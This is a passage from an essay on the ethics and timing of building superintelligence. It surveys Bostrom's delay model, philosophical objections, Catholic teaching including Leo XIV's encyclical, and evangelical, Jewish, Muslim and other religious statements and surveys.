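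Bostrom's refinements mostly change how long it is best to wait. The wait is longer for people who would refuse a coin toss between losing their remaining years and doubling them, and shorter for people who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose or less time to spare. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. That would be the best time to pause, typically for months or a few years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

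In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper on when to build superintelligence as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* said that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more complex view.

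### A year's delay

A simple example shows the trade-off in delaying superintelligence. About 0.75% of people die each year. Suppose a woman who faces that average risk has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence if it comes now, and an 82% chance if it comes a year later. If it is delayed, she has to survive both the year and the arrival, so her overall chance is 0.9925 × 82%, or 81.4%. That is better than 80%, so she should prefer to wait. Her overall chance would be the same either way if the later figure were 80% ÷ 0.9925, or 80.6%, so a year's delay helps her whenever it raises her chance of surviving the arrival by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

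Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on a person's own risk of dying. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk is about 0.07%, would gain from a delay that added even a tenth of a percentage point. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year would need almost nine points. Bostrom's model uses a yearly risk of 2.5% for everyone, because a constant risk at that level gives an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, the woman's chance after the delay would be 79.95%, and she should very narrowly prefer not to wait. The share of people who actually die each year, 0.75%, is a better average for a single year, but it would be too low over several decades because the people alive today would grow old.

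Weighing the odds of a good outcome leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably succeed, and a company likewise has no right to decide for everyone whether to risk building superintelligence. The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

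Future generations are also left out, though they would never be born if superintelligence killed everyone. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, more than a million times the present population. Anyone who gives those people equal weight should accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety. Häggström considers this argument unnecessary because he thinks the possible death of everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

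Delay might not make anything safer, either. A year's delay helps only if somebody uses the year to solve the problems that make the launch dangerous. The 82% figure was an assumption, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Computers and algorithms might keep improving while AI development stood still, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous leap once the pause ended. If a badly run pause cut the chance of surviving the arrival to 79%, the woman's overall chance would fall to 78.4%.

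### Life under benign machines

Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch would be at least as good as life today. The philosopher Robert Sparrow disagrees in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets, but Sparrow thinks even being kept as pets would be a disaster.

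Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does, so a slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow concludes that even a friendly one would dominate everyone. He doubts that engineers could build one that was incapable of wanting to harm people. If they did make its motives permanent, any mistake in its idea of human interests would be permanent too.

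Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would count against God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him from power, so people whom Sparrow convinces should also hope that God does not exist. Luck argues that anyone who wants God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. But some people would happily accept the conclusion about God. Also, in the account Luck uses, God's goodness follows from his nature, while a machine's goodness would depend on whether its engineers did their job properly.

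Luck agrees that much depends on the answer. People board planes because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without needing to know the odds of a crash.

Benign machines might also deprive people of purpose. Jonas raised this problem in his criticism of the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that technology would remove drudgery until work and hobbies became the same thing. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas thought that people in such a world would know their work didn't matter, since they could do it badly or not at all with little consequence. This argument seems wrong about friendship and raising children, which people value for other reasons, but it is more convincing about a surgeon whose patients would always be safer with the machine.

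People's responsibility might shrink in a similar way. Jonas believed that people's care for other living beings should match their power over them. If machines made all the important decisions, people would have little power, and so would be responsible for little beyond the decision to give it up.

These objections would be much weaker if people could still switch the machines off and used them only for tasks they chose. Sparrow's argument depends on the common belief that nobody could keep a superintelligence under that kind of control.

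### Harm to the machines

The machines themselves might suffer. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He feared that conscious machines would suffer on an enormous scale. He wanted researchers to replace the ban with narrower rules as evidence and argument allowed.

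Metzinger's moratorium would not necessarily stop superintelligence, since a superintelligent machine might feel nothing, but it would forbid a conscious machine with the abilities of a mouse. The word "knowingly" also limits the moratorium. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so a developer who sincerely thought it impossible could carry on.

Some people think machine suffering is close to impossible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who considered it more than 99.999% likely that the risk to AI welfare "is nothing". Such confidence seems hard to justify while scientists disagree about what consciousness is. Another comment in the survey was that people might make harmful decisions because they mistakenly believed machines were sentient. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues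 that Metzinger's proposal rests on a category error and is unsound in its present form. Even a small chance that machines can suffer could be important because there could be so many victims. But that reasoning has the same problem as Jonas's "never", since a large enough imagined harm can outweigh almost anything.

### The charge of distraction

Other critics, notably the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, think the debate over superintelligence distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In a 2024 paper, they traced the ambition to build superintelligence to overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority). They argued that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both come from this tradition. They also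 argued that the race it inspired harms people now, for instance by exploiting workers and concentrating power. They wanted engineers to build systems that have a defined purpose and that others can test.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues (2024) also argue that existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from AI's more immediate threats. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously. But they argue that extreme hopes and extreme fears both make it harder to decide who should answer for what AI does.

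Legislators and journalists have limited time, so one worry could crowd out another, but whether this happens is an empirical question that the critics' arguments do not settle. If superintelligence could kill everyone, worrying about it is not a distraction. An idea's origins in eugenics also do not make it false.

The two camps also share some objections, despite their quarrel. Gebru and Torres, like the people who fear extinction, oppose trying to build an all-purpose machine intelligence. Truthdig's complaint about consent covers pollution and the unpaid use of people's writing as well as the dangers of future systems, so someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still object that they never consented to the AI already on sale.

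## What does the Catholic Church say?

Most of the secular arguments would no longer hold if superintelligence became safe and the public agreed to it. The Catholic Church uses some of the same arguments, but its teaching on AI starts from a belief about what human beings are, which no safety test or vote could change. This belief has mostly led the Church to set limits on what people may hand over to machines, rather than to call for a permanent ban.

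### Two kinds of intelligence

In January 2025, while Francis was pope, the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a joint note on AI. The note treats superintelligence as a hypothetical possibility, which some people welcome and others fear could "eclipse the human person". It focuses more on an assumption behind both reactions, that the word "intelligence" means the same thing in a human and in a machine.

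AI researchers usually judge intelligence by performance. In the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, objects that this checks only whether the machine gives suitable responses, not how it produces them. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing reason, which works towards a conclusion step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly, and says people develop both through life in a body and through other people. Its examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say. According to the note, AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

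*Antiqua et Nova* is inconsistent about whether AI's limits are permanent. It says that AI has "inherent limitations" because it is confined to logic and mathematics and has no body, but also that it cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. This leaves open whether a machine with a robot body and years of experience in it could overcome those limits. The document's theology suggests that it could not, because it attributes the highest powers of the human mind to the soul.

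The distinction has little bearing on whether anyone can build superintelligence, which by definition only has to outperform people at tasks. A machine with no inner life could design a weapon or run a company better than any human. If anything, the Vatican's account gives more reason to worry about such a machine, because it would be very powerful without having a conscience.

The distinction matters more for how people value one another. The note warns that anyone who equates human intelligence with AI may come to value a person by the work she can do, so that a machine that did her job better would make her worth less. The Church instead holds that her worth does not depend on her abilities, because it comes from God, who created her in his image. This view covers infants and people with severe dementia, who are hard to include in some secular accounts of dignity. The Church also avoids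 Fukuyama's need to find a human quality on which to base dignity, which technology might one day alter. But people who do not share the Church's religious belief need another reason to accept its conclusion.

The note later says that the danger of AI threatening humanity's survival deserves serious attention, though it raises this in connection with autonomous weapons. It also warns against idolatry, saying that anyone who turned to AI as a being greater than herself would be substituting it for God and would end up worshipping a human product. This partially answers Luck, who argued that anyone who objects to living under a friendly superintelligence should also object to living under God. Catholics can reply that God made people and people made the machine. That explains why they would obey only God, but it does not show that obeying the machine would make them less free.

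### Leo XIV's encyclical

Francis died in April 2025. His successor, Leo XIV, chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who had defended workers during the industrial revolution. He compared the rise of AI to that revolution. On 15 May 2026, Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a letter of papal teaching to the whole Church. According to the Vatican's publication notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. The new encyclical was published on 25 May, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the presentation.

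In paragraphs 98 and 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) keeps the two departments' distinction, writing that AI imitates human functions but has neither experience nor conscience. An encyclical carries much more authority than a departmental note, so Catholics can no longer treat the distinction as merely the opinion of Vatican officials.

In paragraph 106 he argues that wanting a slower pace is not the same as opposing progress. This is surely right, since a patient who asks for more trials of a new drug may want the drug as much as anyone. But it does not show that the benefits of a slower pace outweigh the harms. Bostrom also wants progress, and in his model the best delay is short or zero because people would die in the meantime.

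Paragraph 107 concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. Many AI scientists consider it the central problem of superintelligence. Leo thinks solving it would not be enough if a few people chose the AI's morality. The more reliably a superintelligence obeyed its makers, the more influence their moral views would have over everyone else, and perfect obedience would make that influence enormous.

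This is close to the consent objection, but a pope cannot treat consent as sufficient, because the Church teaches that some acts are wrong whatever the majority thinks. If voters around the world agreed on a morality that permitted killing the disabled, Leo would presumably reject a machine aligned with it. He therefore needs wide participation in choosing the values and also some assurance that people will choose good ones, which participation alone does not guarantee.

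In paragraph 110 he calls for AI to be "disarmed" of competitive racing. The military word fits because AI companies face the same difficulty as countries that want to reduce their weapons. A company that fears losing the race has a reason to cut corners on safety, and if it slows down alone, a less careful rival may win. Countries usually insist on disarming together, with inspections. An appeal to conscience can't assure a company that its rivals will slow down too, though it may persuade people to seek an agreement.

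In paragraph 111, Leo also appeals to developers directly. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) summarised the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than profit. An engineer can act on this appeal without waiting for a law, but her employer answers to investors and may not let her do so at work.

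### The worth of limits

Paragraphs 115 to 117 deal with transhumanism and posthumanism. Posthumanists, as *Antiqua et Nova* uses the word, expect technology to change people so much that they may no longer be human. Leo answers both in paragraphs 118 to 122 by defending the worth of human limits.

The earlier note helps explain why a Catholic would value limits. It says that body and soul form a single nature, so a person could not leave the body behind. On this view, Danny Hillis was mistaken about what would survive in his body of silicon. The note also says that people need one another to learn and to love, so a being that needed nobody would lack part of what makes a human life good.

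The Church had applied similar reasoning to genetics long before. In *Dignitas Personae* (2008), the Vatican's doctrinal office accepted gene therapy in principle if it treated disease in the patient alone, but rejected genetic engineering for enhancement. It saw attempts to create a new type of human being as expressing a wish to take the Creator's place. Like Sandel, the Church defends limits but exempts medicine, so it has the same trouble saying where medicine ends and enhancement begins.

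Bostrom attacked the defence of limits in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), arguing that people praise some limits only because they have never been able to remove them. In the story, a dragon representing ageing eats thousands of people every day, and because nobody can stop it, wise men teach that being eaten is natural and gives life meaning. When engineers work out how to kill the dragon, the king realises that they could have done so years earlier if people had not made excuses for it.

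A Catholic could reply that Leo is defending the existence of limits on human life, not their current level. This would also meet the reversal test, since he need not claim that a lifespan of 80 years is better than one of 70 or 150. But it makes the defence much weaker against modest enhancement, because someone who lived to 150 would still grow old, need other people and die. The argument counts mainly against the hope of abolishing limits altogether, which the most ambitious promoters of superintelligence offer.

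### Why safety would not settle it

In these paragraphs, Leo objects to racing, to moral control by a few and to the dream of outgrowing humanity, but he does not ask for superintelligence to be prohibited. The Church also sees much good in technology. *Antiqua et Nova* describes science and engineering as a way for people to work with God in perfecting creation, and praises AI's ability to bring together knowledge from different fields.

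If engineers proved that a superintelligence would never injure anyone, Leo's worries about racing would mostly disappear. He would still object if a handful of people had chosen its values, though an open and democratic process might partly address that concern. He would also object if people let the machine make their moral decisions, or came to think less of human beings because it outperformed them. Engineering could not answer those objections, because they are about what people owe to themselves and one another.

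These are also objections to how people might use or regard a superintelligence. A machine that found cures for diseases and left every serious decision to humans could avoid most of them. The Church's intrinsic objection therefore supports strict limits on a superintelligence's role more clearly than a ban on building one. A Catholic could still argue for a ban on the grounds that people would never keep such a powerful machine within those limits, but that argument rests on a prediction about human behaviour, not on doctrine.

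Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and theologian who has advised the papacy on AI, went further than the encyclical's passages on AI development by signing the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional prohibition. He signed in his own name, without committing the Church. The Church has demanded bans on acts it considers wrong in themselves, such as human cloning.

### The commission and the October address

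Leo set up a commission on AI the day after he signed the encyclical. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), a commentary on the letter, the commission brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it. It can help the Vatican speak and act consistently on AI, but it has no authority over companies or governments.

Some of its members met outside experts at a conference in the Vatican on 30 October 2026. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Church on bioethics, organised the event with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Attendees included Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. A month earlier, Leo had said that concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" but that he was not in "panic mode", according to Channel NewsAsia's *Pope says concerns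 about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026).

Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that his first point to the meeting was that the future of AI is not predetermined. This matters to anyone who wants to stop or slow superintelligence, because a common excuse for building it is that somebody will do so anyway.

His second point was that machines are "tools, not persons". He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity". This practical argument also applies to some extent to companies, which the law already treats as persons and whose owners can often avoid paying for the harm their companies cause. But it does not settle what people would owe to a machine that could suffer. Metzinger's fear of mass suffering among conscious machines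 is compatible with holding their makers fully responsible.

Leo's third point was that people must never delegate decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force, which must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". His examples were people whose names end up on a target list or in a border control database. According to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, he also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

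A superintelligence would make this standard very hard to meet. If a machine understood a military crisis far better than the general in charge, the general could approve its advice without being able to judge it. His oversight would be neither effective nor informed, even though he gave the order. Read strictly, Leo's rule would keep superintelligence out of such decisions even when it would save more lives than a human would. Sparrow would agree, since he thinks people are not free under a machine they cannot overrule, even if it treats them well.

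Leo's remaining points were that AI must serve the common good and that the world needs institutions to put known ethical principles into practice. He called the need for institutions the "most urgent" challenge, the Associated Press reported, and asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. He did not include a ban on superintelligence among his five considerations, although one of the meeting's organisers was campaigning for one. He is right that many principles are familiar, but they have not settled whether a smaller risk of extinction justifies a delay that leads to deaths. An international institution would have to decide that before writing the rules.

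Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that Tegmark still praised the Vatican. Campaigners for a prohibition evidently see the Church as an ally even when it does not repeat their demand.

### Too hostile, too mild or mistaken

The investor Marc Andreessen strongly opposes the slower pace that Leo defends. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". In November 2025 he mocked a social media post in which Leo had asked AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, then deleted his reply. But a company that delays a drug to test it does not murder the patients who die during the trial, and calling a delay murder is even less fair if the untested product might kill everyone.

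Some Catholic thinkers have been much more hopeful about technology than Leo. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who died in 1955, believed that evolution was drawing human minds together towards a final union with God, and that machines were helping. In 1962 the Vatican warned Catholics about errors in his work. The theologian Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister, developed his ideas in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020), which presents AI as a continuation of evolution. Catholics who think this way reject a sharp line between people and their tools because tools have helped make people what they are. But the past direction of evolution does not show that its next step would be good for anyone.

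Catholics could also find Leo too mild, judging by the Church's reasoning elsewhere. In the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), John Paul II argued that "the mere probability that a human person is involved" was enough to forbid killing an embryo. If a probability justifies an absolute ban there, a 10% chance of killing every person on Earth would seem to justify one too. The best reply is that someone who destroys an embryo intends to destroy it, whereas AI developers do not intend to kill anybody. Catholic ethics allows people to risk unintended harm for a sufficiently serious reason, but to justify a risk of that size, the reason would have to be extraordinarily serious, far more serious than commercial advantage.

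*Antiqua et Nova* was already out of date about what AI can do when it appeared. It described AI systems as "narrow", typically built for specific and limited functions, and its examples included answering questions and generating images. By then a single general-purpose model could translate, write programs and discuss theology. This mistake does not undermine the document's claim that machines lack understanding, but it may have made superintelligence seem more remote than it was.

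In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing challenged the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to machines. He was not much impressed by theological arguments, but he answered this one on its own terms. He thought it implied a serious restriction on God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. He argued that engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. Catholics can reply that God has given no sign of giving souls to machines. But if God could do so, Leo's statement that machines are not persons describes what God has chosen to do, and examining a machine's circuits could neither confirm nor refute it.

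## What do other religious bodies say?

The pope can commit the Catholic Church to a position on AI. Most other religions have nobody with that authority, so their positions come from committees, conventions and groups of signatories, and often bind no one. Most of these statements are about how believers should use AI, but in a 2025 letter, a group of American evangelicals opposed building machines beyond human control, while also urging President Trump to win the AI race.

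### Evangelicals and Southern Baptists

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. In April 2019 its policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, including the convention's president and theologians from other denominations.

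The statement has twelve articles, each with affirmations and denials, which the commission reprinted in *The Work of Our Hands*, its guide for churches. In Article 3 the signers accept that AI often exceeds human ability at processing data, and they welcome its help with moral decisions. But they deny that people may give up their moral responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created", which is broad enough to cover superintelligence. This requirement is easier to satisfy than Leo XIV's demand for informed oversight, because a general can be responsible for an order he does not understand.

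In Article 4, the signers reject medical AI as a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings", which puts them on the bioconservative side of the dispute over enhancement. They also deny that anyone but Christ can finally abolish death, which some promoters of superintelligence hope to do. This denial implies that the attempt will fail, but not that it is wrong.

In the last article the signers say they do not fear the future, because nothing people create could thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearers of his image. Christians who trust in providence have not usually expected it to spare them from plagues and wars, so that trust gives them little reason to be careless with dangerous AI, even if a reader could take the article to mean that AI will never cause human extinction.

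Some of the early criticism came from Christians who work in technology. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the statement before publication, told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" about how sin affects the development of AI. He also wanted a more positive account of what AI could do for society. S. Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical and an AI scientist, wrote in an article excerpted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019) that he found the document disappointing but was glad to see religious leaders take an interest.

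The whole Southern Baptist denomination took up the subject in June 2023, when about 12,800 delegates met in New Orleans and overwhelmingly approved a resolution on AI. Richard Land, who led the ERLC for 25 years, said in The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that he thought it was the first official statement on AI by any denomination. He also explained that such resolutions don't bind any Southern Baptist person or institution, but are a serious sign of the denomination's consensus.

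In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, the Southern Baptist Convention calls on government and industry to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment". It expects new technologies to surpass human ability "in particular ways", which falls well short of superintelligence. Both a supporter of a ban and a company that tested its models thoroughly before releasing them could appeal to the phrase about utmost care.

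### The letter to Trump

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent Trump an open letter about AI. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Moore had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign and that Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. The Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists.

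The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) includes the text and its signatories. The signers include Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. They want Americans to develop AI tools quickly for medicine and other practical uses, but they oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked Trump to create an advisory council, or to give the task to an existing body, and to include religious people and ethicists, but they did not ask him to ban anything.

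They also told him that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, and that there was no alternative to winning the race. These positions are compatible if the race is to build the best tools. But Perrigo writes that Trump saw it as a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Perrigo defines as AI that can do any task better than a human expert. The winner of that race would have built something very close to what the signers oppose, and the signers gave Trump no way to tell when a tool had become a machine they oppose.

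The words "that nobody knows how to control" make this an objection about risk. Moore went further when he later called creating such machines "immoral". The signers also hint at a deeper objection when they say that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. Genesis supports this less clearly than they suggest. Adam tends the garden before he sins, but exhausting toil comes afterwards as a punishment, and many believers would be glad to have machines do it.

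### Guidance for ministers

In April 2026 Lifeway Christian Resources, the Southern Baptist publisher, invited pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist institution to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee. They helped write Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which came out in June with the support of the presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries. The statement advises local churches, which govern themselves.

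The drafters allow ministers to use AI for tasks such as research and editing, provided they check the results and discuss this use openly with their congregations. They say ministers should not pass off a machine's work as their own or let AI replace counselling, and should be very careful about uploading church members' personal information. The same month, the denomination's annual meeting affirmed the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology, according to Baptist Messenger (2026).

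The Brentwood drafters took no position on superintelligence. The omission is understandable, since pastors have to decide how to prepare their sermons and have no say in what AI companies train. But the drafters also thanked God for the many believers who work on AI. In its guide, the ERLC considers how a pastor should advise a church member who is developing AI in the technology industry, and begins by encouraging the member because "We need more Christians involved in this space". Anyone who thought building superintelligence was wrong in itself would have to tell some of those Christians to resign.

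### The image of God, idols and Babel

Genesis says that God made human beings in his image. Like the Vatican, Southern Baptists conclude that a person's worth does not depend on what that person can do. *Image and Artifact*, an unsigned Christian statement that does not bind any church, adds that the image is more than intelligence or language, so a machine with both would not share in it. On this view, a superintelligence could outperform everyone without making anyone worth less, which is reassuring but is not a reason to avoid building one.

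A better reason comes a little later in Genesis, when God gives humans dominion over the earth. The 2019 signers deny that anyone should use technology to "usurp or subvert" that dominion, which they believe God entrusted to humanity alone. A superintelligence that ran the world kindly and competently would still have taken over a job that God gave to people. Sparrow reaches much the same conclusion without mentioning God. The objection would hold even if a superintelligence were proven safe, but it does not apply to a machine that leaves people in charge.

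The argument from idolatry draws on Psalm 115, which describes idols that have mouths but cannot speak and warns that people who trust in them will become like them. *Image and Artifact* argues that a machine that does speak is more tempting, because people may treat it as a god even though it can never be one. Perrigo recalls that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged colleagues to chant "feel the AGI" at company gatherings, though this may have been only high spirits.

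The psalmist mocks idols for being powerless, so his argument would not apply to a superintelligence. A believer would have to rely instead on the commandment to worship God alone, however impressive the alternative. Idolatry also requires an act of worship, so people could use a far more powerful machine without committing it, though they could already commit it with today's chatbots.

*Image and Artifact* calls the hope of reaching immortality by uploading minds, merging with machines or engineering a singularity "a tower of Babel raised in silicon". A singularity is a runaway advance in technology, like the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. In the Babel story, in Genesis 11, people who share one language start to build a city, and a tower that will reach the heavens, to make a name for themselves. God sees that nothing they plan will be beyond them, so he confuses their language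 and scatters them.

The Babel comparison fits people who expect technology to abolish death. It fits the AI industry as a whole less well, because Babel's builders worked together on one project, whereas AI companies compete, and Leo XIV blames that competition for much of the danger. Someone who thought the builders' mistake was unity could use the story to argue against a worldwide treaty on AI.

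The main reply to these arguments also comes from Genesis. God tells the first humans to subdue the earth and puts Adam in the garden to cultivate it, so the reply is that making things is part of humanity's purpose. The 2019 signers describe the right use of AI as obedience to this command. *Image and Artifact* cites J. R. R. Tolkien's idea that people are "sub-creators", who imitate God by making things out of what he has already made. The theologian Ted Peters, who signed the letter to Trump, sees transhumanists as offering theologians a chance to contribute to human flourishing. But in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, Peters (2024) also warns that a realistic view of original sin makes it harder to discern what is good and to avoid "messianic hubris".

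The reply shows that Christians may build AI, but not that they may build every kind. Adam's task was to look after the garden as well as work it, and a caretaker who released something he could not control would be doing his job badly. A Christian who reasons this way is objecting to the risk, as a secular critic might.

### Other faiths

Jewish scholars were discussing artificial beings long before computers. In Jewish legend, a golem is a man of clay whom a sage brings to life with sacred letters. Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, decided that a golem could not be one of the ten people required for public prayer. In 2019 the Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved a paper by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. He asked who is responsible when a machine breaks religious law on its owner's behalf, and whether a machine could ever perform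 a religious duty or count as a person. These questions would matter a great deal if superintelligence existed, but they are different from whether anyone should build it. The committee guides Conservative rabbis, who make the final decisions for their congregations, and it has no authority over Orthodox Jews.

Sunni Muslims have no central authority, so one scholar's fatwa does not bind the others. In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with companies including Microsoft and IBM. Muslim and Jewish leaders from the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel signed it in January 2023, and leaders from Buddhism and other Asian religions signed it at a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024. The signatories endorse principles for designing and using AI, such as transparency, impartiality and privacy, but the text does not mention superintelligence.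 They could commit only themselves or their organisations, not a whole religion.

Some Muslim and Christian congregations have studied the subject themselves. AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* offers each religion a free five-unit course. The two organizations tested the material with local partners, including a mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute funded the project. The courses are not religious rulings, and the organizations expect members of the same group to reach different conclusions about what to do.

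Eastern Orthodoxy consists of self-governing Churches, so a patriarch can speak only for his own. Even a council has trouble speaking for all of them. The bishops who met in Crete in 2016 issued a joint message that discussed the dangers of biotechnology, but four of the fourteen Churches stayed away.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a much clearer chain of command. In March 2024 its leaders published principles for the Church's own use of AI, covering spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and accountability. They apply to people who work for the Church and don't cover whether companies should build superintelligence. Individual members disagree about technology. One signed the letter to Trump, while the philosopher Lincoln Cannon argues that Mormonism requires transhumanism. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (2026) summarises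 his view that humanity should learn to become "compassionate creators". It draws on Mormon theology but is not the Church's official position.

No institution can bind all Buddhists or all Hindus. Buddhism's first precept protects living beings whether or not they are human, so a Buddhist might take Metzinger's fear that machines could suffer more seriously than a Christian who believes that no machine could have a soul.

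### What believers think

In September 2025, Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend church at least once a month. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% were not and 11% were unsure. The Brentwood drafters cited this figure, but it is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence, because a churchgoer might simply worry that people will take their questions about God to a chatbot instead of a pastor. The respondents were also divided about ordinary uses of AI, with 44% seeing nothing wrong with pastors using it to help prepare sermons and 43% disagreeing.

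Among churchgoers with evangelical beliefs, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of other churchgoers. People over 65 were also less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to say they were unconcerned. Lifeway compared groups by one characteristic at a time and did not break the results down by politics, so the gap between evangelicals and others might partly reflect age or party.

A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of American adults thought AI threatened humanity. Business Insider reported that 70% of Trump voters saw a risk to civilisation, compared with 60% of Biden voters, and that evangelicals were also among the most concerned. Many evangelicals voted for Trump, so these figures cannot separate the effect of religion from that of politics.

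The sociologist John H. Evans did more to separate religion from other beliefs, although he asked about human enhancement rather than AI. In *The US Religious Public and Radical Human Enhancements*, he used a nationally representative survey to study attitudes to changes that would give people abilities no human has ever had. According to Religion Watch's *Current Research* (2026), churchgoing conservative Protestants were the most opposed, followed by Catholics and then by people with little interest in religion, while atheists and agnostics were much more supportive.

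Evans found that three secular ideologies fully explained these differences. One was scientism, the view that people should get their values from science. A conservative Protestant and an atheist who agreed on these ideologies would therefore be expected to give similar answers about enhancement. Even among Christians, the ideologies explained people's opinions better than their theology did. Religion could still be relevant, since churches may be where many people learn to distrust scientism. But if the same pattern holds for superintelligence, sermons about Babel may persuade fewer people than campaigners hope. A survey could test this by asking religious and nonreligious people of the same age and party whether anyone should build superintelligence.

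Many believers who worry about AI use it anyway. The research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults and 442 Protestant pastors in late 2025, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God but use it*. Christianity Daily reports that 48% of practising Christians in the survey trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. Barna did the research with Gloo, a company that provides technology to churches and stands to gain if they use more of it.

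### The cost of refusing

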